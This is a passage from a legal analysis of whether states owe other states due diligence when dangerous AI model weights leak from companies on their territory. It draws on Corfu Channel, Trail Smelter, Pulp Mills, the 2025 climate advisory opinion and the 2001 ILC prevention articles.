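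B would still have to show that A had let its territory be used for an act contrary to B's rights. The theft wrongs the company and perhaps A itself, but it affects B only if someone later uses the copy against B. B could answer that the mines also did no harm until the ships arrived. But a moored mine has only one use, whereas the buyer of a stolen model might run it for years to write advertisements. B's argument would be stronger if the developer had withheld the model as too dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because A could then hardly claim that it saw no threat to anyone abroad.

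Once copies are circulating, Corfu Channel is mainly useful for the duty to warn. If A knows that a dangerous model has leaked and other governments do not, A is in something like Albania's position as the warships approached. Elementary considerations of humanity seem to apply across borders. But the Court relied on them together with two other principles, in a case about mines still lying in Albanian waters, so it is impossible to say whether they would have been enough alone. A warning would also achieve less after a weight leak. The British captains could have avoided the mines by turning back, while a hospital could only reduce its risk by repairing its software and watching its network more closely. That would justify prompt notification even if the benefit were modest.

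At this stage, the state that most resembles Albania may be the one where the stolen model is being used, rather than A. Suppose the buyer runs the model in a data centre in State D and attacks B's hospitals from there. D has authority over the building and can have the machines switched off. Once B has told D where the attack comes from, D can no longer claim ignorance. A has no comparable control, because its police cannot enter the data centre. The Corfu principle could thus give B a good claim against D for sheltering the user, but only a weak one against A for losing the model.

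### Whether the rule binds states in cyberspace

All of this assumes that the obligation in Corfu Channel covers computer operations, which some governments do not accept. A group of government experts agreed in a United Nations report (2015) that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information and communications technologies. The experts listed this as a voluntary, non-binding norm, and the General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus. In setting out how international law applies, they also chose their verbs carefully, writing that states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts but "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not commit them from their territory.

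A later expert group explained in 2021 that the norm applies when a state is aware, or has been notified in good faith, that an internationally wrongful act is coming from or passing through its territory. The state is then expected to take all appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the problem. UNIDIR notes that this does not require a state to monitor all computer activity in the country. States in a parallel UN process open to every state could not agree on wording about due diligence for its final report that year, although according to UNIDIR (2026), both groups acknowledged the international community's commitment to the 2015 norms.

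Even as a voluntary commitment, the norm applies poorly to a weight leak. It concerns internationally wrongful acts, and a theft by ordinary criminals is not one. The principle in Corfu is wider, since it covers acts contrary to the rights of other states. The norm also would not clearly cover an employee who walked out with the weights on a drive. Because it does not call for general monitoring, A could comply with it while knowing very little about its AI companies.

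Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) make the strongest academic case for binding duties in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*. They think the debate has focused too much on whether states have accepted a rule with that name. In their view, international law applies to computer operations unless states have agreed an exception, so no new rule is necessary. States already have a patchwork of duties to prevent, stop and redress harm. These include the Corfu principle and duties to prevent significant transboundary harm, protect human rights and respect the law of armed conflict. Each requires reasonable efforts, online as well as offline.

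The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, an influential study by a group of legal experts, had reached a similar result more simply. Its Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The experts derived this rule from a general principle of due diligence, for which they relied chiefly on Corfu.

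Kenny (2023) replied in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* with *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*. He holds to the conventional understanding that due diligence belongs to particular primary rules and is not an independent source of obligations. He reads Corfu as a case about innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass peacefully through certain waters, and so does not treat it as authority for computer networks. He also cites the Bosnian genocide judgment, in which the Court said that duties to prevent vary from one instrument to another.

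Kenny then finds no customary rule specific to cyberspace. Custom requires general practice by states together with *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. He knows of no case in which a state stopped a harmful cyber operation because it believed the law required it to. Several states openly conduct operations in foreign networks, which he considers inconsistent with such a rule. He adds that if states had a general duty covering everything private people do on their territory, the long negotiations over voluntary standards in fields such as business and human rights would have been pointless.

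Kenny is persuasive about state practice but less so about Corfu Channel. The Court based Albania's obligations on general principles and did not include innocent passage among them. It held Albania responsible before it considered whether the British ships had a right to be there. When it found the Hague Convention inapplicable, it did not look for earlier practice on peacetime minefields. This supports Coco and de Souza Dias's view that a general obligation need not be proved again for each new danger. But Albania had conceded the obligations that would follow from knowing about the mines, so the judges never had to defend the principle against a serious challenge or define its limits. One sentence on an undisputed point is weak support for a duty covering all computer networks. B would also have to identify the right that an attack by private criminals had violated, a question that the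 damage to the British warships did not raise.

Governments disagree in similar ways. Kenny reports that by the end of 2023 a growing number of mostly European states had issued statements supporting due diligence obligations in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands endorsed a binding duty, Romania explicitly relied on Corfu Channel, and Ireland and Costa Rica also drew on human rights and humanitarian law. These states differed over how much a government must know, what it must do and how serious the harm must be.

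Argentina said that international law contained no such obligation for cybersecurity. Israel warned against importing rules from other fields and described cooperation between national computer emergency teams as voluntary. The United Kingdom took the wording of the UN norm as a sign that state practice was still insufficient. The United States said it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* that would support a general obligation. New Zealand was not yet convinced, and added that any duty should depend on actual knowledge and require only reasonable steps within the state's capacity. Requiring actual knowledge would defeat most claims based on what A's regulator ought to have discovered about a developer.

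These statements are at least three years old, and individual governments may have changed their positions since. In June 2026, UNIDIR still listed the legal status of due diligence, the expected conduct, the required knowledge and the threshold of harm as open questions. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and may eventually narrow these questions.

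For weights, the division matters most in the states where developers are based. Most of the known leaks and near-leaks since 2023 involved American companies, and the United States has declined to accept the general obligation on which B would rely. Mistral is French, and France has endorsed the duty, so it would find it harder to deny. But an employee who uploads a model to a public website has not carried out a cyber operation against anyone, so France could accept the duty and still say that it did not cover the Miqu leak.

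## Trail Smelter and Pulp Mills, where states answered for industrial plants

Disputes over pollution give the best support for a duty to act on a foreseeable risk, as opposed to a known danger. Two of the leading disputes concerned privately owned plants. Canada paid for damage that a smelter's fumes did to crops and timber in the United States, and Uruguay lost part of a case about pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. State A would be in a similar position if a dangerous model leaked from one of its AI companies, because the danger would come from a lawful business that A had allowed to operate. One difference is that a plant releases fumes and waste water for years, so people can measure and reduce them, while a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once.

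### The smelter at Trail

Trail is a town on the Columbia River in British Columbia, about seven miles in a straight line from the American border. A Canadian company, Consolidated Mining and Smelting, had run a zinc and lead smelter there since 1906. According to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (2006), a reprint of the arbitrators' two awards, the smelter emitted about 5,000 tons of sulphur a month in 1916 and almost 10,000 in 1930. The sulphur left the chimneys as sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms plants, and air currents carried it down the valley into Washington State.

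A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes were causing damage and paid some of the farmers. The settlements stopped after August 1928, when residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the American government had raised the matter with Canada, and the two governments had referred it to the International Joint Commission, which deals with questions along their border. In 1931 the Commission put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. It recommended a trust fund for people who had suffered losses but allowed nothing for lost taxes or trade, according to the United Nations reprint of its report.

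In a convention signed in Ottawa in April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and both governments promised to carry out the decision of three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman. The arbitrators would decide whether the smelter had caused damage since then, whether it should stop, what measures it should adopt and what compensation was due. The tribunal wrote that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, so the United States did not have to show that a private company's fumes were an act of the Canadian state, and Canada had little reason to argue that it had supervised the company well.

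The United States asked for about $2.1 million, including interest. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, of which $16,000 was for timber and the rest for farms and other land. It found no proof of harm to livestock or to property in the town of Northport. Shopkeepers whose customers had become poorer received nothing, because the tribunal considered such losses too indirect and remote. It also refused to reimburse the American government for investigating the fumes, a cost the government had claimed as damages for the violation of its sovereignty.

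Much of the dispute was about what had damaged the forests. American experts generally blamed sulphur dioxide, while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, fires and unwise logging. An American smelter at Northport had also damaged trees in the area before it closed in 1921. The tribunal thought the experts were honest but suspected that each side overstated its favourite cause. It relied heavily on automatic recorders that both governments had installed along the valley, which measured when the gas arrived and in what concentration. Where the damage was certain but its amount was not, the tribunal followed American case law and accepted a reasonable approximation.

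### The test of 1941 and the operating regime

The case is famous for the tribunal's holding, in its second award in 1941, that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory or to people or property there. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and the claimant establishes the injury by "clear and convincing evidence", which in American law requires more than showing that something is probable.

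The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air or water pollution. They took the test largely from disputes between American states before the United States Supreme Court, including one in which New York had failed to prove that New Jersey's sewage plans would pollute New York Bay. These cases were a natural source because the Ottawa Convention required the arbitrators to apply American law as well as international law, and Canada did not contest the general principle that a state must protect others from injurious acts within its jurisdiction. But the reliance on American cases made the award weak evidence, at the time, of what states outside North America accepted. The award became important because later courts and governments adopted the principle.

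The tribunal added that, considering the circumstances, Canada was responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct. According to the next sentence of the award, the Canadian government had a duty, apart from its undertakings in the Convention, to ensure that the smelter operated in conformity with Canada's international obligations. This supports a narrower reading than one in which a state answers for whatever its companies do abroad, which would be contrary to the ordinary rule on private conduct. State B would want to quote the sentence on Canada's duty because it requires the government to control a private firm. The sentence does not specify how much control is enough, which the arbitrators did not need to decide.

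The tribunal spent far more effort on the smelter's future. During a trial period from 1938 to 1940, which Canada paid for, two scientists directed a study of the valley's air using balloons, aircraft and new instruments. The tribunal then limited the roasting plants' sulphur emissions to between zero and 11 tons an hour, depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. If a recorder six miles below the smelter showed 0.3 parts of sulphur dioxide per million for two successive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them completely if the air was very still.

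The company also had to send both governments monthly summaries of its operations, and investigators from either country could inspect the smelter at reasonable times. After 1942 either government could ask a commission of scientists to change the rules. The tribunal rejected an American proposal for fixed payments whenever the gas exceeded certain concentrations, because such payments would have hampered the smelter unnecessarily.

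By the end of the trial period, better control of the fumes seemed to be working. The United States claimed another $34,807 for the three years to October 1940 but failed to prove that the fumes had caused any injury then. The arbitrators still decided that an indemnity would be due for any future damage, even if the company had followed every rule, once the two governments had arranged how to handle such claims. Canada thus had something close to an obligation of result, but it had accepted arbitration on those terms.

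### The mills on the River Uruguay

The second dispute arose under an existing treaty. Argentina and Uruguay share the River Uruguay, and in 1975 they agreed on a Statute for its use and set up a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had breached the Statute by authorising two mills near Fray Bentos. The Spanish company ENCE planned one and abandoned the site in 2006. The Finnish company Botnia built the other, the Orion mill, which opened in November 2007.

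The Statute required a state planning any project that might affect navigation, the river's regime or the quality of its water to inform CARU first. CARU then had 30 days to decide whether the project might significantly damage the other state. If CARU thought so, or could not decide, the planning state had to notify its neighbour through CARU and give it enough technical data to assess the likely effects. The neighbour then had 180 days to respond. If it objected, the two states had another 180 days to negotiate, after which they could go to the Court.

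Uruguay did not follow this sequence. CARU asked for ENCE's environmental assessment in October 2002 and again in April 2003, but received a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised ENCE's mill on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the full assessment later that month. Uruguay gave CARU no documents on the Orion mill before authorising it in February 2005. It also approved preliminary construction work while the two governments were still negotiating, which breached its duty to negotiate.

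Uruguay pointed out that representatives of both companies had told CARU about their plans before the authorisations. The Court did not accept this as a substitute, because the Statute placed the duty to inform on the state. This would matter for AI if states agreed on a duty to notify one another. If the United States had owed Australia notice of the Medicare breach under wording like the 1975 Statute's, OpenAI's email would not have fulfilled the US duty.

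Argentina argued that these failures automatically breached the substantive duties to protect the river too. The Court disagreed, holding that the procedural duties served to prevent harm but that a state had to answer for each kind of duty separately, according to its content. Uruguay could have consulted Argentina fully and still breached its substantive duties by allowing a heavily polluting mill. The Court eventually found that Uruguay had skipped the consultation but that the mill it allowed broke none of the rules on pollution.

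### Prevention, vigilance and assessment

Three paragraphs of the Pulp Mills judgment explain what protecting the river required, and lawyers now cite them on subjects far removed from rivers. Paragraph 101 traces the customary principle of prevention to the due diligence that a state owes in its own territory. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to another state's environment.

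The Court supported this by quoting Corfu Channel on what a state must not "knowingly" allow, but the duty it then described does not depend on knowing about a particular event. The Court did not explain the change. The difference matters considerably for B. An audit that revealed weak security at an AI company would be of little use under Corfu Channel, but under paragraph 101 it would show the kind of foreseeable risk that calls for diligence. The obstacle is that paragraph 101 concerns damage to the environment.

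In paragraph 197, which deals with private companies, the Court interpreted Article 41 of the Statute, which required both states to adopt rules and measures to prevent pollution. It held that a state had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance", and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them. A state would be responsible if it failed to act diligently in enforcing its rules on an operator under its jurisdiction. A claimant who relies on this duty therefore does not have to show that the operator's conduct is attributable to the state. Although the Court was interpreting a treaty between two countries, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on the paragraph in 2011 when describing due diligence in deep-sea mining.

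In paragraph 204, the Court found that states had so widely accepted environmental impact assessments that general international law now required one wherever a proposed industrial activity might have a significant adverse effect across a border, particularly on a shared resource. A state that allowed such works without first assessing them could not claim to have exercised due diligence. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, an analysis published two days after the judgment, Payne (2010) treated the recognition of this general duty as the judgment's main development.

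The Court left the content of an assessment mostly to each state's own law, which should take account of the project's nature, size and likely harm. The assessment had to come before the project began, and monitoring had to continue throughout the project's life. The Court found that the instruments Argentina relied on imposed no duty to consult nearby residents, and noted that Uruguay had consulted them anyway. A state can therefore meet the requirement with a fairly modest assessment if it carries one out in time.

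### Why the mill stayed open

Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had breached its substantive duties. It had argued that a precautionary approach, under which states act against serious risks before the science is certain, should shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. The Court accepted that precaution might help to interpret the Statute but left the burden on Argentina. Uruguay had assessed the project, and the judges were not persuaded that it had ignored other possible sites. The Court found no evidence that the mill failed to use the best available techniques. Data from the mill's first years of operation did not show discharges above the prescribed limits.

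Argentina's best argument concerned phosphorus, which feeds algae, because a large bloom had appeared in the river in February 2009. But the mill added little to the large amount of phosphorus already coming from farms and towns, and the Court did not consider a link between the mill and the bloom established. It found no substantive breach by eleven votes to three. Two of the dissenters, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma, thought the Court should have appointed its own experts instead of weighing the parties' competing reports. A tribunal hearing a dispute about model weights would face the same choice, and few judges could evaluate the evidence unaided.

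Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the Orion mill. The Court refused because a remedy must suit the injury and the nature of the breach. Once the negotiation period had ended, the Statute did not prohibit Uruguay from building without Argentina's consent. The mill had not broken the rules on pollution, and Argentina had not proved the harm that demolition would have remedied. By thirteen votes to one, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties and that declaring this was appropriate satisfaction. The breaches were over, so the Court had nothing to order Uruguay to stop, and it saw no special reason to demand guarantees against repetition.

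Uruguay therefore lost on procedure and kept its mill, although it had to go on monitoring the plant and cooperating through CARU. The judgment shows how little a claimant gains from proving a procedural breach alone. A government might conclude that it can ignore a duty to consult with few consequences, though Uruguay did spend four years defending the case.

### The road along the San Juan

Paragraph 204 left open how a state should decide whether a project is risky enough to need an assessment. The Court addressed this in December 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, whose border partly follows the San Juan River. Costa Rica complained, among other things, that Nicaragua had dredged the river without assessing the effects. Nicaragua made the same complaint about a road almost 160 kilometres long that Costa Rica had built, much of it beside the river.

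The Court extended the duty from industrial projects to any proposed activity that may cause significant harm across a border. Under its ruling, a state must first check whether the activity carries a risk of such harm, based on its nature, scale and location. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour in good faith where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

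Nicaragua did not need to carry out an assessment, because its dredging was modest and the evidence showed no risk of significant harm. The Court found that Costa Rica's road did carry such a risk, since it was large, close to the river and partly on steep ground. Costa Rica offered no evidence that it had checked for this risk before building, and studies made after construction began did not count. It argued that a border emergency justified building at once, but the Court found no such emergency.

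Nicaragua, too, received only a declaration. It could not prove that sediment from the road had caused significant harm, because the road contributed at most two per cent of the river's sediment. The Court also did not rule on whether Costa Rica should have notified and consulted Nicaragua, since the missing assessment had already put Costa Rica in breach. If a state never assesses whether its AI companies pose a risk abroad, a court may likewise find that this failure is its only breach.

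### Proof, harm and fault

In all these cases, a claimant seeking a remedy for harm had to prove the harm. *Trail Smelter* set the formally stricter standard, clear and convincing evidence, but was lenient about proof of the amount of damage. In *Pulp Mills* the Court followed the ordinary rule that whoever alleges a fact must prove it, but it also expected the respondent to help by producing relevant evidence it held. That expectation would help B, though the Court did not say what would happen if a state refused.

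The cases differ more on whether harm is enough to show a breach. In *Trail*, once the United States had proved damage and its source, Canada owed compensation, and the arbitrators never asked whether Canadian officials had been careless. Under paragraph 197 of *Pulp Mills*, Argentina would have had to show a lack of diligence as well as pollution. Canada had agreed to answer for the smelter's damage, but A has made no such promise about model weights. If B claimed only that a model escaped from A and hurt people in B, a tribunal would therefore be much more likely to follow *Pulp Mills* than *Trail* and ask what A had failed to do.

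A procedural breach, by contrast, does not require harm. It is also easier to prove, because B need not explain how a thief entered the developer's network to show that A never assessed the danger. If A did assess it, A can produce the document.

### Licences, inspections and assessments for AI

The duty of vigilance over private operators applies to model weights with little change. A developer that stores dangerous weights is a private operator under A's jurisdiction, and A can license, inspect and punish it. If A's inspectors never visit, or companies ignore its regulator's orders without consequence, the failure looks much like the one described in paragraph 197. However, neither the Trail Smelter award nor the Pulp Mills judgment contains the rules that A would have to enforce.

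A licence would also fix when A's duty begins. Uruguay had to inform CARU after a company applied for its first environmental authorisation and before granting it. In a country where training a frontier model needs no permit, officials may have no application to examine or decision to delay. The Court has not yet had to decide how the duty of assessment applies to private activities that a state does not license, because the mills needed authorisation and the works on the San Juan were government projects. B would argue that a state cannot escape the duty by choosing not to examine an activity, and this seems right, at least where the danger is widely known.

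A prior assessment for weights would cover who might steal them and what a thief could do with them abroad. Engineers can estimate a mill's discharges from its design, but a developer may not know what a model can do until it has been trained. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the finished model's abilities. An assessment made only before training could miss such abilities, so the Court's insistence on monitoring throughout a project's life is at least as important for weights as for mills. Theft might also be unlikely but capable of causing very great harm, a combination that the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention treat as a risk.

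Notification transfers less well to AI models. Argentina was the only state across the river, whereas a leaked model could be used against almost any country. State A cannot consult all of them for 180 days about each new model. A detailed notice could also help thieves, since a neighbour judging the security would need the same technical data that a hostile intelligence service would want. State A could reasonably tell other states what a model can do but withhold where and how the company stores it.

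The same objection applies to the right of inspection at Trail. Letting American investigators into the smelter created no risk that they would steal it, but foreign inspectors with access to a developer's secure systems would be new insiders who might steal or leak the weights. A's refusal to admit them would therefore not by itself suggest that it had something to hide.

A would also not have to guarantee perfect security. The Trail tribunal discussed a Swiss case in which the canton of Solothurn objected to a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau that endangered its territory. The Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting but later allowed it to resume after improvements, even though some risk remained. It held that Solothurn could not demand more precautions near the border than Aargau took at ranges in its interior. By analogy, B could expect A to protect foreigners from a stolen model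 as seriously as it protects its own population.

### A single act of copying

The operating regime at Trail worked because the injury depended on how much gas reached the valley and for how long, so cutting emissions soon reduced the harm to crops. The harm from a weight leak does not depend on quantity and duration in the same way. Once a thief has a complete working copy, reducing the developer's outgoing traffic does not limit what the thief can do with it.

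A regulator could still borrow the method by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, requiring an alarm above a certain level and collecting the logs every month. These measures might stop a theft before it was complete. But while the recorders near Trail measured the gas that was doing the damage, a traffic log would show only that something unusual might be leaving. It would not show a leak in which an employee carried the weights out on a drive.

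Mistakes made during a trial period would also do more lasting harm with model weights than they did at Trail. The Trail arbitrators could spend almost three years on experiments because heavy fumes one morning in 1938 would damage some crops and lead to better rules for 1939. A tribunal might well order a similar trial period for a frontier developer, which could improve the protection of the developer's next model but would do nothing about the model that had already leaked.

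Causation would be harder to prove as well. At Trail and Fray Bentos the plant itself was the alleged source of the harm, whereas a stolen model harms a hospital only if someone chooses to use it for that purpose. A tribunal could still connect the attack to A's negligence, since weights are guarded to keep them from such people, but neither case is authority for this step. The Canadian experts argued that fires and insects could have killed the trees, and B would face a similar argument that the attacker could have used another model that anyone can download. B would rarely have evidence as good as the readings from the valley.

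These differences make the duties that apply before a leak more useful to B than they were to Argentina. B could claim that A had never assessed the danger without having to prove a theft, a victim or an attacker's identity, and it could do so while the developer still had the only copy. A declaration at that stage might help B more than compensation later, if it led A to act. But B would first have to find a court with jurisdiction. The United States and Canada agreed in a convention to submit their dispute to arbitrators, and Argentina could sue because the 1975 Statute let either party go to the Court. The judges still declined to consider Argentina's complaints about noise and bad smells, because the Statute did not cover them.

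## The 2025 climate opinion and whether the duty of prevention covers AI

The pollution cases concerned neighbouring states and plants whose effects scientists could trace. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the same duty of prevention to climate change, which has no single source and affects every state. Its advisory opinion explains more fully than the earlier judgments what a careful government must do, and much of it would help State B's case. But the opinion concerns environmental harm, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. B would have to show that the duty also covers harm to hospital computers, and perhaps to bank accounts.

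### Prevention beyond the border

The United Nations General Assembly asked for the opinion in March 2023. Advisory opinions do not bind states the way judgments bind the parties to a case, but they carry great weight as statements of what the law already requires. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, points out that the judges were unanimous on every point of the operative part.

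According to the UN's published text, the Court found that the duty of prevention covers the climate system. It rejected some participants' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, and not a global process to which everyone contributes. The Court had already recognised in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control, and the climate system is part of the environment.

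This weakens one objection State A might raise. A leaked model may pass through servers in a dozen countries before anyone uses it against B, but A could no longer argue that the duty requires a direct path from its territory to B's. However, the Court extended the duty only to a new part of the environment, not to a new kind of harm. If someone used a leaked model to open the valves of a chemical plant and poison a river in B, B could at least describe its loss as environmental, but it could hardly do so if they used the model to encrypt patient records.

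The duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. Brunnée thinks this corrects an impression left by the *Pulp Mills* and San Juan cases that a state that skipped preventive steps breached the substantive duty only if harm followed. On her reading, a failure to assess a risk can breach the duty of prevention itself, and a claimant needs to prove harm only if it wants compensation. The Court stated that responsibility does not depend on damage. It was less clear about combining procedural and substantive obligations, because it repeated that states may have to answer for each separately. The point about damage is more useful to B. If the duty covered weights, B could complain about missing security rules, and not only about a missing assessment, before any theft.

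### How strict the standard is

Due diligence remains an obligation of conduct. Its requirements depend on the circumstances, but the Court wanted them determined objectively. A government's sincere belief that it had done enough would therefore not, by itself, show that it had met the obligation.

The more likely and serious the possible harm, the more a state must do to prevent it. For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent" and required heightened vigilance because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had established the danger beyond dispute. B could not simply apply the same standard to AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI much more strictly, but they accept that scientists have reached no consensus on whether it threatens human survival.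 The evidence may be much better for narrower dangers, such as one model's skill at breaking into networks, and B would do well to base its case on those.

A state must also seek the scientific information it needs to assess a risk, and new knowledge can raise the standard it must meet. *Corfu Channel* had left open whether a state can be responsible if it only ought to have known of a danger. Under the climate opinion's approach, A could not protect itself by declining to test what its companies' models can do, so governments would have less to gain from not questioning their AI firms.

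Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay either. The Court treated precaution as a guide to how much care the duty of prevention requires. It agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Repeated intrusions into a developer's outer systems might be such an indication, even if nobody could tell whether the intruders could reach the weights.

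The Court expects more of capable states. It quoted the International Law Commission's view that the degree of care depends partly on a state's economy, resources and systems of government. It accepted that a state without the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it might not be in breach, although it exempted no state altogether. The United States, home to most of the companies in the known incidents, could hardly plead a lack of money or expertise. A small state where a developer only rents a data centre might do so more successfully.

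States must use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, although its cost may matter. They must also take account of current international standards, including non-binding ones and recommended technical practices. Voluntary security standards for model weights could therefore become evidence of what A should have required, even if A never agreed to be bound by them.

Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, counts seven elements of due diligence in the opinion: appropriate laws and their enforcement, science, standards, capability, precaution, environmental impact assessment, and consultation with other states. The Court allowed states to assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities, as long as they assess particularly significant projects individually. A could do the same for AI by conducting a general review of how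 its companies store weights and assessing each of the most capable models separately.

Climate law also has treaties that help define the standard. The Court considered that a state that complies with them fully and in good faith probably also complies, in substance, with its customary duties. No treaty does this for model weights, so neither A nor B could compare A's conduct with an agreed list of measures. A tribunal would have to build the standard from the general factors.

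### Many contributors and private companies

A will probably argue that its leak made little difference because many capable models already exist. The Court faced a similar argument about emissions. It held that a risk of significant harm may come from the combined acts of several states and of private actors under their jurisdiction, even where it is hard to identify any one state's share. Each state must still act with due diligence, and an injured state may pursue one responsible state without pursuing the others. A therefore could not escape a finding of breach just by pointing to models that other countries allow anyone to download.

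The comparison with emissions is imperfect. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it comes from, and the Court noted that scientists can determine each state's total contribution. Nobody tracks contributions to the misuse of AI models in this way, and the leak of one unusually capable model might matter more than a hundred minor leaks. These differences help B if A's companies had the only model that could have done the harm, but hurt B if the attacker could have used another model. Either way, B would still have to prove a causal link to obtain reparation.

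Some participants argued that states are not responsible for the emissions of private companies. The Court replied that the question of attributing private conduct does not arise, because the wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate with due diligence. It said that fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences might amount to such a failure. If the duty of prevention covers model weights, the same reasoning would apply to AI companies.

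The Court added that states owe their obligations to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. Even a state that the breach did not injure may therefore demand that it stop, though that state cannot claim reparation for itself. Brunnée concludes that the same must be true of every duty to prevent environmental harm. But the Court based its view on the interest all states share in the atmosphere, the high seas and other common parts of the environment. B's hospital network is not a common resource, so B's allies would find it harder to bring a claim of their own.

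### The 2001 Articles on Prevention

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover more than pollution. The Commission adopted them in the same year as its Articles on state responsibility, but the prevention articles are primary rules, which set out what a state must do about dangerous activities. They are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who prepared the Commission's drafts on the subject as its special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them.

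Under Article 3, the state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Other articles require it to make the activity subject to prior authorisation, to assess the possible harm first, and to notify and consult the states likely to be affected. In an emergency, it must warn them without delay. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and supplies as much information as it can. That would partly address the worry that notices could help thieves, since A could describe a model's dangers while keeping its storage arrangements secret.

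B's difficulty is the scope of the Articles. Article 1 applies them to lawful activities that involve "a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, whether or not the two states share a border. It defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A therefore could not dismiss a potentially disastrous danger merely because it was unlikely. In the Commission's view, "significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial.

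A working group's draft from years earlier, which the United Nations published, already contained the words about physical consequences. It also included, in square brackets, activities that involve no risk of significant harm but cause it anyway. The final Articles omit that category, so they would not help B against a state that had no reason to see any danger.

In its commentary, the Commission explained that it left out harm from monetary, social and economic policies to keep the subject manageable. It also required the harm to flow from a physical quality of the activity itself, and gave the example of a weapons stockpile. The risk that the explosives will blow up by accident is inherent in storing them. But the use of the weapons in war is not a consequence of storing them, so the Articles do not treat that possible use as a risk of the storage.

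A would rely on this example. The computers that store a model might catch fire, but the danger to B comes from what a thief's customer later decides to do. B could answer that the Commission was thinking of weapons their owner still controls, not weapons that have left the owner's control. It could add that the Commission's stated purpose was to exclude economic policy, which has nothing to do with criminals attacking a hospital. Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the requirement that the harm flow from a physical quality of the activity.

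### Power grids, bank accounts and pathogens

Suppose the buyer of a leaked model uses it to shut down part of B's power grid in winter, and people die of cold and equipment burns out. These results are plainly physical harm to persons and property. Under the Commission's explanation, however, the case probably falls outside the Articles, because the outage is caused by attackers choosing a target and sending commands to it, not by any physical property of the stored weights. A tribunal that gave more weight to the purpose of Article 1 than to the commentary might still apply the Articles, and this is one of the examples here in which B would have a fair chance.

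Financial loss is easier to classify. If the buyer uses the model to empty accounts at B's banks, B could argue that the stolen money is property, which Article 2 protects. That argument would probably fail, because nothing physical happens at any stage and the loss is close to the economic effects that the Commission wanted to exclude. A claim over stolen state secrets would be no stronger. If an attack locks a hospital's records, the locked files are not physical harm, but a patient's death from a delayed operation is. B would therefore base its case on the harm to patients rather than the cost of restoring the files.

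Help with biological weapons fits the definition of risk better than any other example. The chance that a leaked model enables someone to make and release a dangerous pathogen may be small, but the result could be disastrous, and disease is clearly physical harm. However, the causal chain from A to the harm is long, because the model supplies knowledge and people must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and decide to release the pathogen. The Articles would apply much more naturally to the laboratory, since a pathogen can physically escape, and the state where the laboratory stood would be the state of origin for that activity.

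To show that the duty covers A, B would have to argue that weights are hazardous because of the knowledge they hold. A tribunal would worry that this argument also covers textbooks and university courses, which contain dangerous knowledge too. B could propose limiting it based on the evidence A had at the time. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model gave unusual help with pathogens, and the developer had withheld the model for that reason, the danger would be specific, unlike a textbook's. This would make the risk foreseeable, but the leaked information would still not be a physical consequence.

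Even if B's claim falls outside the 2001 Articles, it could still succeed if customary law contains a wider duty than the one the Commission wrote down. Article 1 limits only the scope of the Articles themselves, and Article 18 leaves other obligations under treaties and custom untouched.

### Whether there is a general duty not to harm other states

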